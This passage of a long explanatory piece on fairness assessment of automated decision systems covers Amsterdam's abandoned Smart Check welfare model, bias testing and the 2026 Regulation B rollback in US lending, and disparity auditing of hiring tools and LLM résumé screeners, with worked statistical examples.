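Amsterdam took many of these steps for a welfare model called Smart Check but still abandoned it. MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported the story in June 2025. The Pulitzer Center also published their main article, as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

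When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators. Investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the person's home unannounced, and payments may be delayed during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over this initial screening. It wanted fewer investigations and for a higher share of them to find real problems. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

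The preparation was unusually thorough. The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can interpret, and used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

Comments from the Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, led the city to drop some features, including age. But in March 2022 the Council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

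The data also had warning signs. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and more than half were labeled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

For its fairness measure, the city chose the share of each group's members whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The figures from Lighthouse Reports for the original model show how much depended on that choice:

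| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, as the city measured it, but a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong.

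The city found this bias through a form of silent running, in which it ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and experts reinvestigated the flagged cases without any consequences for the applicants. It also measured its caseworkers' bias, which organisations rarely do before launching such a system. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

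The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among cases that did not deserve investigation. In tests, this nearly removed the gap by nationality, and the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city did not try to correct the other gaps, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

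Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that fixing the average for migrants would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, for example. The city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023, and nearly 1,600 applications went through the model. The direction of the bias changed:

| Comparison | Caseworkers | Original model | Reweighted model in tests | Live pilot |
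|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | Non-Dutch about 30% more likely | Roughly equal | Dutch more likely |
| Sex | Women wrongly flagged more often | Men 14% more likely | Men still more likely | Women 22% more likely |
| Parenthood | City did not check | Full-time parents more likely | Gap widened | Applicants with children more likely |

The model also flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding those that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which the city could have corrected easily, but a low threshold does not readily explain why the bias reversed. Some of the change may have been due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of them and 12.3% of the men, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1 to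 6 percentage points. If both rates were twice as high, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The staff wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

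### Whether the assessment failed

The testing succeeded in an important sense, because the city discovered that the model did not work and stopped before making it permanent. The city also let outsiders check the results. European privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, so the figures are somewhat uncertain, but few public bodies have allowed this much scrutiny.

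The earlier parts of the assessment were weaker. The city knew that its labels were subjective and that its training cases were unlike ordinary applications, but reweighting could not fix either problem. The city used it to equalise one figure for nationality without establishing why the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. The Participation Council had also asked whether the project should exist, and the city treated that objection as something to overcome. De Zwart suggested using prediction instead to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Mistakes would then do much less damage, because the predictions would be used to offer help.

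The pilot's design also made its results harder to interpret. The city had decided to judge the model on bias and on whether it outperformed caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, so the city could no longer compare the two. But according to the Pulitzer Center article, a caseworker reviewed the same applications as the model. Neither account mentions numerical limits for stopping. Such limits would have given the staff and Groot Wassink a shared basis for deciding whether another year of testing was reasonable.

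The public record is incomplete too. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register lists the impact assessments and human checks, and marks the system as out of use. It does not include the pilot's results or name anyone who approved the pilot. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selects cases better than staff.

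Stopping was reasonable, because the model had shown no benefit to weigh against its bias. But the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had already found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the project, objected that returning to the old process was also a decision. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

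## Assessment in lending

A lender decides who receives offers, whether to approve each loan, how much to lend, what interest to charge and what to do when payments stop, often with a separate model for each decision. An assessor should describe all of these decisions, because a lender could approve two groups at the same rate and still charge one of them more interest.

Wrongly refusing or approving a loan hurts the applicant. Someone wrongly refused may be unable to buy a car or a home, while a borrower who cannot repay ends up in debt with a worse credit record, as in the credit score simulation. The lender shares the cost of a default but loses only a little profit when it refuses a good customer, so its profits are a poor measure of how much a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant.

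### People who never apply

Approval rates cover only the people who apply. Suppose a lender's market contains 10,000 creditworthy people in each of two groups, and its advertising persuades 2,000 of them in group A and 1,000 in group B to apply. If the lender approves 80% of the applicants in each group, the approval rates are equal, but 1,600 people in group A get loans and only 800 in group B do.

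The lender can look for this kind of gap by comparing its applicants with the population of the areas it serves, testing the model that selects people for offers, and finding out at which step people abandon their applications.

US law now gives lenders less reason to check whether their practices discourage applicants. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), used to cover acts and practices that would discourage people from applying because of a protected characteristic, but since July 2026 its discouragement rule has covered only statements. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, explains that decisions about where to open branches or advertise no longer count as discouragement by themselves.

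### Thin files and noisy scores

A lender observes repayment only for the applicants it approves. It also knows less about applicants with thin credit files, so their scores are less accurate, even if they are right on average.

That loss of accuracy can shut out good borrowers. For example, a lender might have full files on one group of applicants and thin files on another. In each group, half are good risks with a 95% chance of repaying, and half are poor risks with a 75% chance. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is at least 90%.

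| | Full files | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of repaying | 85% | 85% |
| Good and poor risks that the score classifies correctly | 90% | 70% |
| Repayment rate of those who look like good risks | 93% | 89% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 0% |

The two groups are equally creditworthy and the estimates are right on average for both, but nobody with a thin file gets a loan. With a cut-off of 89% for thin files, half of the applicants with thin files would be approved, but 30% of those approved would be poor risks, compared with 10% of approved applicants with full files.

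Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson's *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021) found that credit scores in the US mortgage market predict default less accurately for groups that lenders have historically under-served. The main reason was that these groups' credit files contain less useful information, not that the scoring models fit them badly. The paper estimated that equally precise scores would cut the disparity in approval rates by about half.

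Retraining the model on the same files is therefore unlikely to help much. Rent or bank account records might help more, but the lender should check whom they cover, because rent records will not help people who live with relatives.

Approval rates also may not show which groups' risk a model overestimates or underestimates. Goel and co-authors (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform. Loans to men and to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other groups, because the platform's model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Including race and gender in the model would have corrected the errors, but fair lending law does not allow it. The audit covers one platform and only people who received loans, so it does not show how the platform treated those it refused. It does show that a lender should compare predicted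 with actual repayment in each group to find out whose risk its model misjudges, and in which direction.

### How US lenders test their models

US lenders have decades of experience with this work. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) is the first empirical account of how they do it. The researchers approached more than 100 people and interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organisations. They did not speak to anyone from a small lender or a state regulator, and some interviewees may have wanted to make their employers look good. The interviews predate the federal rule change of 2026.

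Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair lending law described a designated unit for this work. The unit usually starts by rating each model's risk. Models that directly affect customers rank highest, so those that approve or price loans receive the deepest review.

Staff next review the variables, checking that none is a protected characteristic or an obvious proxy for one and that each has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. They may also measure how strongly each variable is correlated with a protected characteristic. Many institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. Green variables have a clear and defensible relationship to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and models may not use red ones. The lists help prevent disparate treatment, but a model that uses only green variables can still produce a large disparity.

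High-risk models therefore also go through tests of disparate impact. If a model would approve 54% of group A and 34% of group B, the usual measures look like this:

- The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by the other's, or 34/54 = 0.63.
- The marginal effect is the difference in the chance of approval, or 20 percentage points.
- The standardised mean difference is the gap in average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the averages are 680 and 640 and the standard deviation is 80, it is 0.5.

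Testers look for gaps that are both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice, but each institution sets its own limits.

One lawyer's institution uses a different test. It compares the default rate the model predicts for each group with the group's past rate, and considers the model low risk if it does not worsen the disparity. A well-calibrated model will nearly always pass, because its average prediction for a group matches the group's recorded defaults. The test therefore checks accuracy, but does not show whether another model could do the same job with a smaller disparity.

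Most testing covers only race and sex, although the law protects several other characteristics. An engineer said that firms had little interest in testing for the others because regulators seemed satisfied. Lenders generally impute race from names and addresses. Black and colleagues think that regulators' acceptance of imputation has perversely discouraged lenders from asking borrowers their race, even where the law allows it.

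### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

When a model fails the disparity tests, many institutions look for another that performs about as well with less disparity. Most interviewees described drop-one analysis as the main method. The lender removes one variable, retrains the model and measures performance and disparity again. It then puts the variable back and removes the next.

This works reasonably well for a formula with a dozen variables. In a model with hundreds, the remaining variables can often make up for the missing one, so the disparity hardly changes. The method also never tests removing two variables together or changing anything else about the model. Several engineers told Black and colleagues that the method no longer suits complex models.

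A few firms search much more widely by building thousands of candidate models with different variables and settings. They then choose the one with the smallest disparity among those that perform within 1–2% of the best. Some use group data only to compare the finished models, which their lawyers find easier to accept than using it in training.

Testing even thousands of candidate models cannot prove that no better one exists. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method for linear models that either finds a less discriminatory model within set performance limits or certifies that none exists. The certificate covers only models built from the same variables, so better data might still allow an improvement.

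The lender also has to decide how much performance it will give up, and neither regulators nor courts have set a number. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three common rules of thumb. An alternative model may count as viable if its performance is within one to two percentage points of the preferred model's, falls within the confidence interval for the preferred model's performance, or is better than that of an earlier model the lender used.

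These rules can lead to different choices. Suppose a lender is replacing a model with an AUC of 0.770. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random borrower who repaid above a random borrower who defaulted. The lender has 8,000 applicants from group A and 2,000 from group B, and each candidate model would approve 5,000 applicants in total.

| Candidate | AUC | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Approval ratio |
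|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: best performance | 0.800 | 4,320 (54%) | 680 (34%) | 0.63 |
| Model 2: one variable dropped | 0.797 | 4,280 (53.5%) | 720 (36%) | 0.67 |
| Model 3: from a wide search | 0.793 | 4,160 (52%) | 840 (42%) | 0.81 |
| Model 4: from a wide search | 0.786 | 4,100 (51.3%) | 900 (45%) | 0.88 |
| Model 5: from a wide search | 0.768 | 4,040 (50.5%) | 960 (48%) | 0.95 |

A lender that accepts no loss of performance keeps Model 1. A lender that tolerates a loss of one percentage point can use Model 3, and one that tolerates two points can use Model 4, which also beats the old model. Model 5 is too inaccurate for any of these lenders.

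The confidence interval is a poor basis for the choice because it depends on how much data the lender has. If the lender measured performance on 10,000 past loans, of which 1,000 ended in default, the 95% interval for Model 1 would run from about 0.783 to 0.817, and Model 4 would qualify. With ten times as many loans, the interval would run from about 0.795 to 0.805, and only Model 2 would qualify. The lender with more data would therefore have to accept a larger disparity from the same set of models.

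Translating the AUC into defaults and money is more useful. Suppose 4.0% of Model 1's borrowers would default and 4.4% of Model 4's, and each default costs $5,000. Model 4 would lead to 20 more defaults, costing $100,000. With it, 220 more people in group B and 220 fewer in group A would get loans. If the lender has money for more loans, it may not have to turn away anyone in group A.

The lender should find out which borrowers account for the 20 additional defaults, since new borrowers in group B may be taking on debts they cannot afford. It should also test the chosen model on fresh applicants, because some of the thousands of candidate models will look fairer than they are by chance. Finally, it should repeat the comparison for its other groups, because a model that narrows a racial gap may widen one between men and women. Interviewees told Black and colleagues that it is difficult to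 reduce disparities for every protected group at once.

### Who makes the final decision

In most of the firms studied, the fair lending team only advises. Business executives decide how much performance to give up and whether to adopt an alternative, weighing its cost against the legal risk of keeping the original. One engineer said that an executive could reject an alternative as too expensive without breaking company policy.

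Companies often accepted very little loss of performance to reduce a disparity, and some accepted none. One vendor described modellers who started with a score of 0.5 on a standard performance measure and refused to consider an alternative that scored 0.49. The same vendor pointed out that a firm may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, and asked why a loss of that size should matter only when it would reduce a disparity. The question is fair, though a firm might answer that it accepts a decline it cannot prevent but has no reason to choose one. A lender could avoid bargaining over its tolerance by setting it before the search for alternatives begins and recording who approved it.

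### The wall between modellers and testers

Many lenders separate the people who build models from those who test them for discrimination, and only the testers can see data on race and sex. These lenders worry that a modeller who knew applicants' race might use it in a model, or appear to have done so, and expose the lender to a claim of disparate treatment.

At some firms, modellers are not allowed to see the test results either, so when a model fails they have to change it without knowing which group was worse off or by how much. The two teams then pass versions back and forth, and one vendor said this effectively requires two complete modelling teams. At least one engineer left a job partly because of the arrangement.

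The separation also makes it hard to find the cause of a disparity, since the people who know how the data and the model work cannot see the disparity. Some lenders have begun to relax the separation. In one arrangement, the modelling team finishes its best model and only then tests for disparities. Another lender gives modellers a tool that estimates a model's disparity without revealing anyone's race. It limits how often they can use the tool, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out which changes affected the result and so indirectly use demographic information to build the model.

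Black and colleagues think lenders are too cautious about using group data while building models, but leave the legal argument to other work. As long as firms fear legal claims over this use, many published fairness methods will remain unused in lending.

### Why examinations mattered more than lawsuits

Financial regulators can send examiners to inspect a bank's lending even if no one has complained, whereas the agency that enforces US employment discrimination law relies almost entirely on complaints. Interviewees said that bank examinations, more than the threat of private lawsuits, determined what their teams did. One lawyer's institution searched for alternatives and documented the search mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination.

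Lenders produce documents because examiners look at them. Before launching a model with a disparate impact, a firm typically prepares a memo that describes the model, lists its variables and test results, and explains why the firm adopted or rejected any alternatives. Such a memo can record a serious search for alternatives or only defend a decision already made. One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical tests for models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify the models as common practice.

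The lack of precise instructions left some firms free to develop thorough searches, but others used it as a reason to do the minimum. Several interviewees wanted regulators to name an acceptable loss of performance. A specific figure would make weak searches easier to spot, but firms might also stop searching once they reached it.

Lawsuits have had measurable effects too. In *Enforcing Fair Lending*, Maury, Suher and Zhang (2026) studied fair lending legal actions against US mortgage lenders from 1991 to 2023. After settlements over discrimination against Black borrowers, lenders denied significantly fewer Black applicants, which offset the earlier disparity relative to competitors. The study also found evidence of a change at other banks in the same city. These findings are compatible with the interviews, because the study covers all legal actions, not only private ones, and measures loan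 decisions rather than how firms test models. A lawyer in the interview study also described using news of settlements to argue for higher standards at work.

Examinations depend on regulators being willing to carry them out. Before changing its rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias cases based solely on statistical evidence. Black and colleagues consider this a basic weakness of relying on a regulator's discretion.

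### The federal rule of 2026

The CFPB's new version of Regulation B, published on 22 April 2026, took effect on 21 July. Since 1977 the regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", meaning liability for disparate impact, to apply to credit. The new text states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for one. A neutral criterion can still be illegal if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to help or harm a protected group.

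CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The Act makes it illegal to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under other laws whose wording refers to an action's consequences. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" one, because of race. The CFPB finds no such wording in the credit law and argues that the old regulation relied only on congressional committee reports, which cannot override the text. It also worries that the effects test leads lenders to take race or sex into account when setting policies, and discourages new products that might widen access to credit.

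Individuals submitted most of the roughly 64,500 public comments, and a majority of all comments opposed the change. Opponents answered that the Supreme Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" when it first recognised disparate impact in employment, three years before Congress passed the credit law. They cited a 1976 Senate report stating that courts could look at the effects of a creditor's practices, and noted that Congress had rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 to limit the law to intentional discrimination.

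The best argument that the credit law allows disparate impact claims comes from the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans. Like the credit law, that part has no wording about effects, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows such claims. The CFPB replies that this part contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless unless disparate impact claims were possible, and that the credit law has no equivalent. The distinction is plausible, but courts do not have to accept it, because a 2024 Supreme Court decision requires them to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the credit law covers disparate impact and two have assumed so without deciding, though the CFPB considers their reasoning thin.

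Two lawsuits ask courts to strike down the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington in May 2026. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, explains that the complaint alleges a conflict with the statute, an inadequate analysis of costs and benefits, and too little time for comments. The complaint did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending. On costs and benefits, the GAO, the federal audit office, notes that the CFPB expected lenders' compliance burden and legal exposure to fall but lacked the data to quantify either.

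The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed the autumn challenge in Massachusetts on 29 October. Rouzer (2026) announced the case for NCLC, which is among the plaintiffs' lawyers, in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Both cases appear to be undecided.

### What lenders still have to do

A lender's remaining duties depend on the type of loan and the state.

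| Type of claim | Where it still applies |
|---|---|
| Disparate treatment, including intentional use of proxies | All credit, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
| Disparate impact in mortgages and other loans to buy or improve a home, or secured on one | Fair Housing Act, and state housing laws |
| Disparate impact in credit cards, car loans and personal loans | Some state laws; federal claims only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |

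The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation. Repeal would not overturn the Supreme Court's interpretation of the Fair Housing Act, so borrowers could still sue.

NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has written to remind lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. In May 2026, Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law. Lenders everywhere must still keep records and tell applicants why they were refused.

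Federal agencies other than the CFPB have also weakened enforcement. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has ended disparate impact cases. According to Cooley, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair lending examinations.

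### The incentive to assess

The withdrawal of examiners may matter more than the new wording, since examinations kept most testing programmes going. Before the change, one vendor told Black and colleagues that firms test because they fear regulators, not out of kindness. Insurance, where another vendor saw no comparable requirement, had no regular bias testing.

Without a requirement, testing can seem legally risky to a lender. If a lender finds a disparity and leaves it in place, a plaintiff may later use the results as evidence. In 1996 Congress gave lenders a legal privilege for some self-tests, but it covers only tests that create new information, such as sending people to pose as applicants, and not statistical analyses of existing loan files. Choosing a model for its effect on racial disparities also carries a risk, because someone could describe that choice as disparate treatment.

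Mortgage lenders and lenders that operate in New York still have good reason to run the same tests as before. One commenter on the rule expected little change in banks' compliance programmes, because states and private plaintiffs can still bring claims. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may continue to estimate applicants' race when they check their own decisions. A firm that offers only personal loans in states without laws like New York's faces much less legal risk. The Act also protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

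That firm might still assess its lending to increase its profit. Collecting better data on people with thin files, or correcting a model that overestimates women's risk, could reveal good customers whom its competitors turn away. But the firm would have no profit motive to look for alternatives that reduce its profit. In the worked example, a lender that considered only performance would choose Model 1, leave the approval ratio at 0.63, and have no reason to look for Model 3.

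## Assessment in hiring

Employers hire in stages, and software may affect only one or two of them. An assessor should therefore follow applicants from the advertisement to the offer, noting who or what can exclude someone at each stage.

| Stage | What software may do | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Choose who sees the vacancy | Who saw it and who applied, compared with qualified people in the area |
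| Application | Reject anyone who lacks a listed requirement | Whether the job needs each requirement |
| Screening | Score résumés, games or recorded interviews | Pass rates by group for each job, and whether scores predict performance |
| Interview | Suggest questions or rate answers | Whether interviewers see the score before they meet the candidate |
| Offer | Recommend a salary | Offers and pay by group |

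A disparity in hiring may begin before résumé screening, the stage an employer will naturally examine when it buys a screener. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites research by Lambrecht and Tucker in which neutrally targeted advertisements for science and technology careers reached too few women. Fairness Hazard Analysis, which Broccia and colleagues tried on recruitment, is one way to search every stage for sources of disparity.

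Galdón-Clavell, who heads the auditing firm Eticas, studied Barcelona's public employment agency using about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Analysts there turned employers' requirements into keywords and filters, searched a commercial platform called TalentClue, and shortlisted candidates from the results. They could filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did, which keywords they used or whom the search left out. The agency also had no access to the vendor's ranking method. Galdón-Clavell found disparities but could not determine whether they came from the platform, the analysts or the mix of candidates. An employer can make its process easier to assess by logging searches and rejections from the start.

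### What "good employee" means in the data

Employers want people who will do the job well, but their records usually show something else, such as who got the job, who stayed or whom a manager rated highly. Waller and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the applications of people the company had already hired. Such a model may learn the company's past preferences, including those that had nothing to do with the work.

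The hiring platform Pymetrics, which claimed to be free of bias, used a different definition. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the company trained a model for each client on the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role, using random profiles from its database for comparison.

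A "good employee" therefore meant someone who played like the employees the client chose. Unless the client chose its best performers, the model had no information about job performance. If it did, the model depended on the ratings used to identify them. An assessor should ask who selected the employees and on what evidence.

### Whether a test predicts performance

Validating a test means showing that it measures something the job requires. Sometimes the test is a sample of the work, as when a translator translates a page. Otherwise the employer needs evidence that scores predict later performance. The best evidence comes from scoring applicants, hiring without looking at the scores, and comparing the scores with performance a year later.

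Suppose an employer does this with 200 new employees from each of two groups, and half of each group scored above the proposed cut-off.

| | Above the cut-off | Below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: performed well | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Group B: performed well | 62 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
| Both groups | 142 of 200 (71%) | 108 of 200 (54%) |

The test satisfies demographic parity exactly, but nearly all of its overall predictive value comes from group A. In group B, the difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −10 to 18, so the employer has little evidence that the test works for that group. Its members would be as likely to pass as members of group A, but those who failed might have done the job just as well as those who passed.

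If a test predicts nothing about any applicant, equalising scores across groups only gives each group the same chance in a lottery. Drawing lots would cost less, and nobody would take rejection as evidence of low ability.

A weak result in one group can also come from poor performance ratings, so the employer should check those before concluding that the test is at fault. Few employers are willing to hire without looking at scores they have paid for. Many test their current staff instead, which is quicker but leaves out everyone they rejected. Lenders have the same problem with repayment records. An employer that hires 20 people a year will rarely have enough data for either approach and may do better by having applicants do a sample of the work.

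US law requires evidence that a hiring requirement is related to the job only after someone has shown a disparity. The rule comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a power company that required a high school diploma and aptitude tests for its better jobs. Manasturean's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* recounts that these requirements kept most Black employees from transferring to those jobs. The company had not shown that either requirement was related to performance, and employees who had met neither were doing the work satisfactorily. Assessors should ask for this evidence even when selection rates are equal, because it is wrong to reject people with a useless test.

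### The four-fifths rule and its limits

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, the usual employment term for a disparity that deserves investigation. The result depends heavily on which stage of the hiring process one measures. Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs at a large company.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
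| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 | |
| Pass the résumé screen | 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Pass the test | 2,500 (50%) | 2,025 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Pass the interview and start work | 1,000 (40%) | 729 (36%) | 0.90 |
| Hired, out of all applicants | 10% | 7.3% | 0.73 |

Every stage passes, but the whole process fails because the ratios multiply to 0.729 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each stage had a ratio of exactly 0.8, all three would still pass, and group B's overall hiring rate would be about half of group A's. A vendor that supplies only the résumé screen could truthfully report that its product meets the rule.

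A selection process can disadvantage a group at one stage but not in its final result. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, a 1982 Supreme Court case, 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Court held that treating a group equally overall did not excuse a test that had unjustifiably excluded some of its members. An employer therefore needs to check both the individual stages and the final result.

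The ratio also ignores the number of applicants. If an employer selects 5 of 10 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.6, but chance could easily explain it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also require statistical significance, using

z = (s_B − s_A) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)],

where s is a group's selection rate, n is its number of applicants and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. The small example gives −0.9. The résumé screen in the table gives −7.1, so the disparity is almost certainly real even though the ratio is 0.90.

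High pass rates can hide a large difference in failure rates. If 98% of one group and 90% of another pass a background check, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.92, but members of the second group are five times as likely to fail.

For these reasons, the rule is only a guide to which cases deserve investigation, not the legal standard. An employer can fail it and still be acting lawfully, and an employer that passes with a ratio of 0.85 can lose in court if the difference is statistically significant and the hiring test has no connection to the job.

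### Disparities that averages hide

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that Pymetrics models screened between 2018 and 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers at Pymetrics had also found no ratio below 0.8 when they pooled the data.

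However, nobody applies to all positions at once, and US guidelines call for the comparison to be made separately for each job. Among positions with enough data, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants, after a correction for false alarms from running many tests. Those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. These adverse impacts occurred even though the games included no questions about race and the company tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

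Only about 40% of applicants had stated their race, and many lived outside the United States, so the figures are not a count of violations of US law. The study also did not test whether the games predicted performance. It did find a harm that no single employer could detect. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, a higher share than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so a poor result could hurt someone's applications to several employers.

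The Barcelona audit found a similar pattern. Women made up 51.5% of candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a hiring ratio of about 0.93. For full-time jobs, however, the agency shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men, a ratio of 0.76. Women were at no disadvantage for part-time jobs. The records did not include qualifications or experience, so some of the gap may have a legitimate explanation. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but the records included no applicants from this group, so its selection ratio cannot be calculated.

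Real hiring records are scarce, which also affects research on methods. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a way to find individual hiring decisions that bias may have changed, but the two real datasets it uses are census records and COMPAS records of criminal defendants. An employer would need to repeat the test on its own applicants.

### Language models that read résumés

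Researchers can test a language model without an employer's records by giving it identical résumés under different names. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores. The differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

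The instructions that accompany a résumé can also affect a model's decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that telling models to avoid bias worked in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10%, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%.

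The two studies disagree about Black men, so an employer cannot assume it knows which group a model will disadvantage. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the size of the effects may have changed. An employer should test the model it uses, with its own instructions and job descriptions, and repeat the test whenever any of these changes. Changing names will not reveal every problem, because a model may also penalise career breaks or part-time work.

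Human review may not correct a biased recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, they chose candidates of each race equally often. When the simulated AI favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. An employer that relies on recruiters to catch errors should measure how often they overrule the tool and for which candidates.

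### What people notice and miss

Users may not understand disparities even when a tool displays them clearly. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested a dashboard called FairAware on 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard showed four fairness measures and a weighted score combining them for an algorithm that suggested vacancies to job seekers. The researchers had built known biases into the data.

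Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic of their choice. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and only four named the wrong group. But participants did poorly on questions about what the measures and the combined score meant, with a median score of 40% before they used the dashboard and 43% afterwards. Participants who understood more were no better at finding the most disadvantaged group, though those who spent longer on the tasks were.

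Participants who were familiar with statistics or fairness measures felt more confident, but familiarity was only weakly related to how much they understood. Human resources employees did no better than job seekers. When asked to investigate possible causes of a bias, only ten participants used the page designed for that purpose. That page might also have misled them, since the links in its "causal" diagram represent correlations.

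The measures can confuse specialists too. In their discussion, Verheyden and colleagues describe a high impact ratio as a sign of unfairness, although a low ratio indicates unfairness by their own definition.

The participants spent an average of 17 minutes on the tasks, used invented data and faced no consequences for mistakes, so trained staff might do better. An employer could reasonably let staff use such a dashboard to flag disparities, but should check their understanding before asking them to choose a measure or approve a tool.

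### New York City's audit law

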